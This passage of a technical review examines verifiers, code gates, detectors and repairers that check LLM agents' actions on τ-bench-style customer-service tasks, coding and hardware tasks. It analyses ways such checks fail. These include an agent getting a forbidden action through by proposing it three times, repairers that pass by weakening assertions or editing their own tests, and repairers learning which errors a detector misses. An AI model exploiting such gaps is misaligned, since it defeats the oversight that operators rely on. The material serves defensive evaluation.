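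Another possible explanation is the verifier's instructions. 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs contained invented details. In one, the customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent searched for the account of "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. But the verifier's prompt required it to approve all searches for a customer's identity, because that is how the agent obtains the customer number. The verifier was therefore required to approve the kind of call that made this run unsafe. The 94% figure probably excludes most such calls, since otherwise so many runs could not have contained one.

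The table does not show that the verifier reduced safe success either, since safe success was already close to zero in the basic design and was the same or slightly higher in Triad-Safety. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, rates the certainty of the evidence for such a reduction as "Very Low", the bottom of its scale. The evidence comes from one study in one simulated setting, and nobody has replicated the figures.

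The exact numbers may also be unstable. In a separate experiment on the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3.2% of the time with the same 15-turn limit, compared with about 21% in the main experiment. Raising the limit to 30 turns increased the success rate to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 didn't help further.

### Recovery after a block

Sah and colleagues define recovery as completing the task after at least one intervention, whether or not the run was compliant. They summarise it as ranging from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to almost zero on retail tasks. The near-zero figure covers only what they class as safety rejections, and GPT-OSS-20B had just three of those in retail. After the more common policy rejections, the agents in Triad-Safety did almost as well as they did overall:

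| Model and tasks | Success in all runs | Success after a policy rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 5.5% | 6.1% |

Recovery seems low here mostly because the agents failed most tasks anyway. Across both verifier designs, 21.3% of runs with no rejection or tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with only a rejection and 7.7% of runs with both. These groups contain different tasks, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of a rejection.

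When the verifier rejects a call, the actor sees the criticism and tries again, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejects the third attempt, the system carries it out anyway. Sah and colleagues added this rule to prevent endless loops, and they still counted any resulting violation as unsafe. The rule makes the verifier unsound even if all its verdicts are right, because the actor can get a forbidden action through by proposing it three times.

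The rule had little effect on the results. It applied in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and one of those succeeded. In all 28, the verifier gave the same reason each time and the actor failed to respond to it. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had ended those runs instead, only one success rate changed, by a single run. This evidence suggests that a company whose agent can make irreversible payments could end the run or call a person after the third rejection and lose almost no completed tasks.

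The two verifier designs had a clearer effect on computation, using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the basic design. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens per run to about 90,100 in Triad-Safety. Much of this increase occurs whether or not an action is blocked, because the planner and the verifier run at every turn and each reads the growing conversation. No design had a verifier without a planner, so the study can't show how many tokens the verifier adds on its own.

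### Small gates that raised task success

Reddy and colleagues replaced the model verifier with short programs. Each program reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. For example, one program blocks a cancellation unless the reservation is eligible based on its fare, time of booking, insurance and flights already taken.

In a test of four gates on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over five attempts per task. A second experiment with fifteen new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. This consistency matters because a deployed agent usually gets only one attempt, and the company can't tell from the log whether it succeeded.

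Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which may be due to chance.

To check the gates themselves, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. A block was right if the correct solution also avoided the call. They included a fifth gate that was not part of the main test:

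| What the gate checks | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the booking can be cancelled | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Whether the agent read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Rules for basic economy fares (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Whether the number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 100% |

A deterministic check can be wrong in the same way every time, as the baggage gate was. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 12-point gain in success to the cancellation gate, the only one of the five whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, so the gates' effects must overlap or the estimates must be rough. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points.

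The gates add little when the tools already enforce the rules. In the retail part of the benchmark, a forbidden call causes an error and changes nothing. On eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 of 64 attempts without gates to 37 of 64 with them, partly because a bug in a gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

In the airline experiment, Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy but tested them on the same tasks throughout, and they didn't check whether repeating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and was 30 points on a set of eight tasks rich in forbidden actions. If a gate's code crashes, the system lets the call through, so the guarantee holds only while the gate is working. The experiment counts a task as a success if the final database is correct, even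 if the agent skipped a required confirmation, so the 42% isn't comparable with the safe success rates in the Verifier Tax study. The fair comparison is with that study's overall success rates, which Triad-Safety changed by between −3.4 and +0.6 percentage points.

### Checking commands and file edits

The rules in these studies belong to a particular company, while other pre-action checks only test whether an action can work as written. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) studied two kinds of action that coding agents take constantly: running terminal commands and editing files.

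The command checker verifies that a command is well formed, that the program it names exists on the machine, and that the program accepts the options given. Althoubi tested it on 9,930 commands, four fifths of them deliberately broken. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the errors. All the false alarms came from the third, because the checker takes its list of options from each program's help text, which it can't always read completely.

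He reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.0% by having the checker accept a particularly ambiguous type of option. This didn't lower recall, but the test couldn't have shown a drop because none of its broken commands contained an invalid option of that type. He suggests blocking commands that fail the first two checks and only warning about a suspicious option. That seems wise when invalid commands are rare. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid and the checker's error rates stayed the same, only about 22% of its flags would be correct.

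Checking typically takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command once the checker has read the help text. But even the two strict checks can make errors outside the test, such as rejecting an unfinished piece of a command or missing a user-defined shortcut.

With file edits, the main danger is an edit that goes through in the wrong place. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone has meanwhile added a line near the top of the file, the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Althoubi made 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result fixed in advance, and applied them after moving lines or changing the indentation:

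| How the edit identifies its place | Correctly applied | Applied wrongly without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old code exactly | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, allowing approximate matches | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Naming the function to replace was also risky. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of those edits hit a different function with the same name.

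When an edit quotes the code it replaces, the checker can compare the quote with the file. If the code has moved, the checker can find it, and if it has changed too much, the edit fails with an error that the agent can respond to. Approximate matching lets many edits succeed that would otherwise fail, but it is dangerous when one edit changes several places, because 39% of those edits went wrong without an error.

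Althoubi's solution, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quoted code and scores at least 20 points higher than the second-best match. Otherwise it rejects the edit. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

Neither checker tests whether the action is a good idea, so a command that deletes the wrong folder can pass if it is well formed, names a real program and uses valid options. The errors in the study were also artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model, all valid, so we can't tell from the study how many of an agent's own mistakes these checks would catch.

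### Why some gates help more than others

A gate's precision depends heavily on what data it can read. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the customer lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate reads the booking in the database, so the customer's lie doesn't affect the result.

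Sah and colleagues propose a similar fix for invented customer details. A program would check that every identifier in a tool call appeared in an earlier tool result. They haven't tested it. The program would also have to accept details that the customer supplies, or the agent could never look anyone up.

The message that comes with a block can also help the agent recover. In one of the successful Triad-Safety runs, a customer demanded a full refund and claimed to have booked 10 hours earlier. The agent was about to pay, but the verifier blocked the refund with a message that the booking was more than 24 hours old, that it was a basic economy fare without insurance, and that the agent should offer a transfer to a person. The agent did so. Reddy and colleagues also have their gates return a reason, and they acknowledge that part of their gain may come from this information and not from the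 block. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with gates that only reply "rejected".

A system can also help the model write a permitted call. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which uses a solver during generation to exclude calls that would break a rule about the order of actions, for example by reading an account before verifying its owner. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. They rate the certainty of the evidence for full compliance as "Very Low" too. A monitor of yes-or-no answers can replace a wrong answer with the right one, but Agent-C can only find a call that the rules allow, which may not solve the customer's problem.

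Recovering from a blocked action is up to the agent. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same gate and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, gained more when a gate intervened. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on those tasks and from 61.2% to 71.6% overall. This is only weak evidence that stronger models recover better, because the two models triggered the gates on different tasks and nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 experiment.

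Sometimes blocking a call is enough for the task to succeed. If the airline's policy forbids a cancellation, the correct final database often still contains the booking, so the agent may have little left to do after the block. This probably explains much of what the cancellation gate achieved with a weak model. Recovery is harder when a customer is entitled to a refund but hasn't confirmed it, because the agent still has to ask for confirmation, understand the reply and propose the refund again.

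## When the detector and the repairer disagree

A repairer may leave a flagged output unchanged, or make a change that the detector flags again. The two can also agree on a new version that is worse than the original. The table sorts these outcomes by what happens after the check, with short illustrative examples:

| What happens | Common cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags the output, but the repairer declines to change it | A false alarm, or no information to repair with | The detector compares a price in euros with a reference price in dollars | Have the repairer give a reason, and check the reference |
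| The repairer makes a change, but the detector flags the output again | A vague error message, or a detector without the full evidence | An agent keeps proposing a valid order change, but the detector can't see the order's status | Say what would pass, show the detector the evidence, and limit the attempts |
| The repair passes but is still wrong, or worse | The detector checks only part of what matters | The stated total is 110, so the repairer raises a line from 25 to 35 | Add a stronger check that the repairer can't edit |
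| The repairer changes something the detector had passed | The repairer rewrites the whole output | A new record has the right total but a different invoice number | Lock the parts without a flag, and rerun every check |
| Two detectors demand incompatible changes | The rules conflict | A shop added up its receipt wrongly, so the total can't match both the receipt and the sum of the lines | Test the rules together, and decide which one takes priority |

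### When the repairer should refuse

A material's band gap is the energy it takes to free an electron so that it can carry current. Polat and colleagues compared the band gaps in models' answers with values from a materials database. The models reported measured values, but the database values came from a calculation that underestimates band gaps by 1 to 2 electronvolts. The detector flagged 116 answers as errors, and 107 of them (92%) were correct measured values. When the researchers accepted a match with either kind of value, the apparent error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

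A repairer would have been right to leave those 107 answers unchanged, but a language model probably would have changed them. The models usually adopted the database value for other properties, so they would probably adopt an unsuitable one too.

The size of the problem depends on the property. For formation energy, calculated and measured values differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, and accepting either kind saved only 9 answers from being marked wrong. But the problem also arose with a physical constant that reference works list at two standard pressures. Polat and colleagues recommend fixing the conditions of each reference value in advance, accepting any documented convention, and never "correcting" a measured value to a calculated one.

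The repairer also needs a way to leave an output unchanged and give a reason. If the system accepts only changed outputs, it will treat a justified refusal as a failed repair and try again. If the repairer can return "no change, because this is a measured value", the next check can look up whether the value was measured.

### When the detector keeps objecting

A detector may keep rejecting a good output because its input leaves out the evidence. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used a language model as a gate on every database change in the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The gate received only the last 20 messages of the conversation, each cut to 800 characters, or the last 8 if the text was still too long.

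In one retail run, a customer asked for a permitted change to an order. The gate rejected the agent's call five times, mostly for lack of confirmation that the order was still pending. That confirmation was at character 950 of a tool result, too far in to reach the gate. In another run, the shortened conversation given to the gate left out the step where the customer proved their identity. The gate rejected valid cancellation and return requests three times, and the agent gave up. Rewriting the calls was unlikely to help because they were already correct.

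Im tested three versions of the gate, which differ in what happens after a rejection:

- The first records the rejection and lets the change go ahead.
- The second asks the agent to revise the call up to twice, then lets the last draft go ahead.
- The third also asks for revisions, but blocks the change and ends the run if the last draft fails.

Only the third version can block a valid change. With GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks, 17 runs handled the database change correctly only without a gate, and 4 did so only with the third version. Given the number of comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. Agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs without a gate, and the gates didn't reduce this significantly. Im didn't repair the gate and repeat the test, so it is unclear how many failures the missing evidence caused. A gate that reads the database directly, like those of Reddy and colleagues,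 would avoid this fault.

Even when the detector is correct, its message may be too vague for the repairer to act on. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested this with TextWorld, a set of text-based games. A message such as "Command 1 is not admissible" worked much worse than one that gave the location of the error, the command the model had written and the commands allowed at that point. Giving the location alone wasn't enough. It made little difference whether the fuller message was in prose or in a structured record.

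### Why retrying releases more errors

The simplest way to end a disagreement is to keep trying until the detector passes something. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's attempts are right 30% of the time, and the detector misses 10% of the wrong ones and flags 10% of the right ones. The system then releases a right answer on 27% of attempts (0.3 × 0.9) and a wrong one on 7% (0.7 × 0.1). On the other 66%, the detector flags the answer and the system tries again.

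Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for independent attempts. If a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, the chance of releasing a right answer within N attempts is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Replacing a with s − a gives the chance of releasing a wrong answer. With a = 0.27 and s = 0.34, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer released | Wrong answer released | No answer released |
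|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 14.7% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 18.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 20.3% | 1.6% |

The share of released answers that are wrong stays at about 21% (7/34), but the system releases many more answers, so more errors reach the user. Retrying is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 3.9 times (27/7) the benefit of a right one.

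With a weaker model, a larger share of the released answers is wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a formula for this share, which depends on the model's accuracy and the detector's miss rate but not on the number of attempts. In the example, if the model were right only 10% of the time, half of the released answers would be wrong.

Real attempts at the same task aren't independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 30%, and one attempt still releases 27% right answers and 7% wrong ones. But five attempts now release 46% right and 24% wrong, so about a third of the released answers are wrong. The easy tasks tend to get an answer early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard tasks, where any answer that passes is wrong. The fourth attempt adds 2.0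 percentage points of right answers and 3.8 of wrong ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, used the ordinary tests as the detector, and used a more extensive set to find out which programs were correct. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of passing programs that were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models they report, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

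The share of wrong answers also grows if the repairer learns which mistakes the detector misses. In the original example, suppose that each error message helps the model write wrong answers that pass, so the miss rate rises from 10% on the first attempt to 20% on the second and 50% on the fifth. Five attempts would then release a right answer in 63% of cases and a wrong one in 33%. This can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone, if it removes whatever the detector flagged but doesn't fix the underlying mistake.

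An engineer also has to measure the detector again after changing the model. Iyengar found that only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, but 31% of those from GPT-4o did. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were more often wrong if they came from weaker models. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

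### Repairs that pass by weakening the check

In hardware design, engineers describe a circuit in code and write assertions, which are formal statements about how the circuit must behave. A program then tries to prove each assertion or find a case that breaks it. If an assertion fails, either the circuit or the assertion may be wrong. For example, an adder that can output numbers up to 255 must signal a carry for any larger sum. An assertion that mistakenly gives the limit as 256 will flag a correct adder when the sum is exactly 256, and a repairer that trusts the assertion will introduce a bug.

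A repairer that can edit the assertion can make the opposite mistake, changing the assertion until a faulty circuit passes. Yu and Zhang (2026), in *FormalFixer*, tried to prevent both with a system that repairs circuits and assertions together. It treats the original written specification as the authority:

1. A language model adds notes that clarify the specification but never replaces its text. If the circuit or an assertion contradicts the specification, the model marks it as suspect.
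2. Separate calls to the model correct the assertions and any obvious mistakes in the circuit.
3. The verification program checks the result. If an assertion fails, the system traces which signals contributed to the failure.
4. The model reconsiders the assertion before it edits the circuit again. If an edit prevents the verification from running, the system restores the last working version. It makes at most three rounds of repairs.

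Yu and Zhang tested this on 38 human-made and 875 machine-made cases, with deliberate errors in the circuits and the assertions. The language model GLM-4.7 got both the circuit and the assertions right within five attempts in 89% of the human-made cases and 84% of the machine-made ones.

Some repairs passed all the available checks but failed stronger validation. The rates for the machine-made cases show how much the design of the repairer mattered:

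| | Circuit and assertions edited in separate calls | Both edited in one call |
|---|---|---|
| With clarifying notes | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| Without the notes | 12.3% | 9.9% |

The notes more than halved the rate when the model edited the circuit and the assertions separately, but didn't help when it edited both at once. On the human-made cases, the rate was never above 2.6%, or one case in 38.

Yu and Zhang give two causes for these false repairs. The model may weaken an assertion to fit a faulty circuit, or it may misread what the assertion is for, so that the check no longer triggers the fault. They don't report how often each happened. They also found more false repairs in longer circuits, where an edit can satisfy the assertions nearby and break something further away.

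The same risk exists whenever a repairer can edit the test as well as the thing it tests. A coding agent that is allowed to change its own tests can make them pass without fixing the program. The final acceptance check should therefore include at least one test or source that the repairer can't change.

### Changes to parts that had passed

When the repairer regenerates a whole output, the parts that weren't flagged need checking again too. In Polat and colleagues' calculation tasks, 203 of the 205 audited flags concerned facts with no bearing on the answer, but each flag caused the model to rewrite its whole response, which made some correct answers wrong. Rechecking only the flagged facts would not have caught these errors.

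Limiting what the repairer may edit prevents much of this damage. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that reviews measurements of how much light passes through material samples. The original analysis had produced results for 183 of 203 samples, and the agent left those results unchanged. For the other 20, it could adjust only predefined settings of the analysis, not the measured data or the type of model fitted to it. These adjustments produced results for 16 samples, and the agent recorded the other 4 as having no value.

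Limiting edits is not always practical in prose, because correcting one sentence may make the next one wrong. In such cases, the system can compare the repaired version with the original and rerun every check on it, including those the original passed.

### Two detectors with incompatible demands

Suppose a receipt lists items at 40, 25 and 35 euros but shows a total of 110 because the shop made a mistake. One detector compares the AI's record with the receipt and accepts only a total of 110. Another checks the sum and accepts only 100. If the system runs them in turn and repairs the record after each flag, the total alternates between 110 and 100 until the system reaches its limit on repair attempts. Which total is released depends on whether that limit is odd or even.

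If the system runs both detectors on every version, the results will show that each repair fixes one violation and creates another. The system can also store each version and stop when one repeats. But no retry can produce a record that satisfies both rules, so someone has to change the specification. For example, the company could add separate fields for the stated total and the calculated total.

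If the rules are formal, a solver can find the conflict directly. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for models that answer several questions about the same case. The solver identifies a set of answers that can't all be true. The model may then change its latest answer, weaken the claim behind it or withdraw a few earlier answers. The system accepts the repair only if all the remaining claims are consistent with one another and with the facts of the case, though the accepted answers can still be wrong. It stops after a few attempts, such as one to three.

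### Evaluators that disagree about the same run

Disagreements also affect whether a repair or a gate appears to work. Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on 90 tasks in τ²-bench, for a total of 2,160 runs, and scored every run in several ways:

- Native scoring is the benchmark's own method. It compares the final database and the required actions with a reference solution.
- A model judge reads the conversation and the tool calls, then decides whether the run succeeded. Im also tested a version that received the company's policy.
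- A deterministic check, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a run twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed. It also passed both of the retail runs in which the gate had stopped a valid request, so a company using this judge to evaluate the gate would have missed those mistakes.

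To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand. These are the results for the checks that used complete transcripts or database records. The percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs:

| Evaluator | Agrees with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
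| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Deterministic check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Giving the policy to the weaker judges changed little. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it also marked 40 of the 55 correct runs as failures. The policy changed its threshold for failing a run without making it better at telling good runs from bad ones.

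The deterministic check's perfect score is unsurprising, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task didn't call for any change, which is exactly what the check tests. The check is much weaker on other errors. People judged that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database in 53 runs, and the check caught 24 of them, while native scoring caught 40. In most of the runs the check missed, the agent made a change that was needed but got the details or the timing wrong. The check also has to be told in advance whether a request should lead to a change, and a deployed service may not have this information.

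The human labels are also imperfect. Im and the colleague initially disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs, and settled those cases in a meeting. They agreed least on whether the agent had followed the policy, with a kappa of only 0.31 even after they clarified the criterion. On this question, no evaluator did better than labeling every run compliant. The evaluator ranking is therefore more reliable for task success than for policy compliance.

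### Shared blind spots

Agreement between components is weak evidence that an output is correct if they make the same mistakes. When the same model writes an answer, checks it and approves the repair, an error can pass all three stages. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, gives the example of a faulty lemma accepted by both the model that proposes a proof and the model that checks it.

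Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models.

Asking for more votes can therefore make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. If each vote independently has a 10% chance of accepting any wrong answer, a majority of three accepts only 2.8% of them. But if the judge always accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, a majority of three still accepts 10%. And if each vote independently has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time.

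What matters is how much voting increases the acceptance of right answers compared with wrong ones. If T₁ and F₁ are the shares of right and wrong answers that one vote accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ are the shares that a majority of k votes accepts, voting lowers the precision of the accepted answers when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%, and measured success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. This increased the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on how many answers the judges could choose from. Because extra votes can help on one set of questions and fail to help on another, an engineer has to test them.

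In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) deliberately combine the roles of detector and repairer in a system for world models. A world model predicts what an environment will look like after an action, for example where an agent will be in a maze. It represents the scene as a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. The numbers in a prediction can be plausible but represent something impossible, such as an agent passing through a wall.

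MEND uses a second network trained only on real changes in the environment. For each prediction, the network computes a direction and a distance, which together indicate how the prediction would have to move to become more like a real next state. Alrasheed and colleagues use this output, called a score, in three ways:

1. The overall size of the score detects an error. A large score means that the prediction is far from any state that could follow the current one.
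2. The size of the score in each patch shows where the error is.
3. The direction of the score gives the correction. If z is the prediction, s is the score and σ is a small constant, the corrected prediction is z + σ²s. The system repeats this step several times and keeps the version with the lowest detection score.

The method found errors better than it corrected them. A randomly chosen bad prediction had a higher detection score than a randomly chosen good one 80% of the time in a simple environment with a wall, and 69% of the time in a maze. A single correction improved almost every prediction, but it reduced the average error by only 6.4% in the wall environment and 3.0% in the maze.

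The detector and the repairer can hardly disagree here, because both use the same score. If the score is near zero, the system reports no error and makes almost no change, even if the prediction is wrong. For example, a prediction may show the agent in a place it could have reached, but not with the action it took. The network doesn't take the action into account, so it can't detect this error. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried a detector that does use the action, but it did no better than chance.

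Choosing the version with the lowest score also prevents the acceptance check from revealing the score's mistakes. They avoided this problem in their evaluation by comparing the corrected predictions with what happened next. A deployed system needs a similar outside reference, at least for a sample of its outputs.

### Rules for settling a disagreement

When the attempts run out, the system still has to do something with the output. Each of the common rules accepts a different kind of error:

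| Rule | Errors it accepts | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The detector wins | Wrong outputs that the detector misses, and the loss of good ones that it keeps flagging | Exact rules, such as a file format, when the detector has all the evidence |
| The original stands | Real violations that the repairer couldn't fix | Originals that are usually right, with unreliable flags or risky repairs |
| A separate check decides | Errors that both checks miss | A database, hidden tests or another independent source is available |
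| A person decides | Human mistakes and delays | Rare, costly or ambiguous cases |
| Nothing is released | The loss of outputs that were right | A missing answer does less harm than a wrong one |

Letting the detector overrule the repairer can lower the success rate if there is only one attempt. Iyengar reports that an agent that fixes problems in real software solved 32.5% of them on its first attempt. When the system released only the attempts that a model-based detector approved, the share fell to 25.1%, because the detector had rejected some correct fixes. The detector also blocked wrong fixes, which the success rate doesn't count, so following it could still be the better choice if a bad fix does serious damage.

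Calibrated Answer Repair keeps the original when it has no valid edit, and the break-even rule shows when this makes sense. In the band-gap test, at most 8% of the flags were correct, so keeping the originals would have been much better than changing them. In the retry example, more than 95% of the flags are correct. If the system released the original in the 12.5% of cases where all five attempts fail, correct answers would rise by about 0.6 percentage points and wrong answers by about 12.

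Releasing the last attempt is just as risky if the detector has flagged that too, because the detector then only delays a forbidden action. Im's second gate did this, as did the system in the Verifier Tax study that carried out an action after three rejections.

A separate check can make a large difference if its errors are independent. In the retry example, suppose that an answer must also pass a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors. With five attempts, the system would then release a right answer in 74% of cases, a wrong one in 2%, and nothing in the other 24%. If the second detector made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the result would still be 69.5% right and 18% wrong. A second detector is therefore more useful if it draws on different evidence than if it checks the same text again.

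A person can recognise that a rule or a reference is wrong, which the detector and the repairer may be unable to do. But *Theorist Toolbox*, whose author sorts a model's objections to proofs by hand, warns that this sorting can fail too and doesn't measure how often. Reviewers also need better evidence than the detector had. In Im's retail runs, a reviewer who saw only the gate's shortened conversation might have rejected the same valid requests.

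Releasing nothing worked well for the four samples that the laboratory agent couldn't analyse, because a missing value is easy to notice and a false one could mislead later experiments. But releasing nothing isn't always safe. If a customer asks to cancel an order before it ships, doing nothing means the order goes out. For requests like this, the system has to tell the customer it hasn't made the change and pass the case to a person in time to act.
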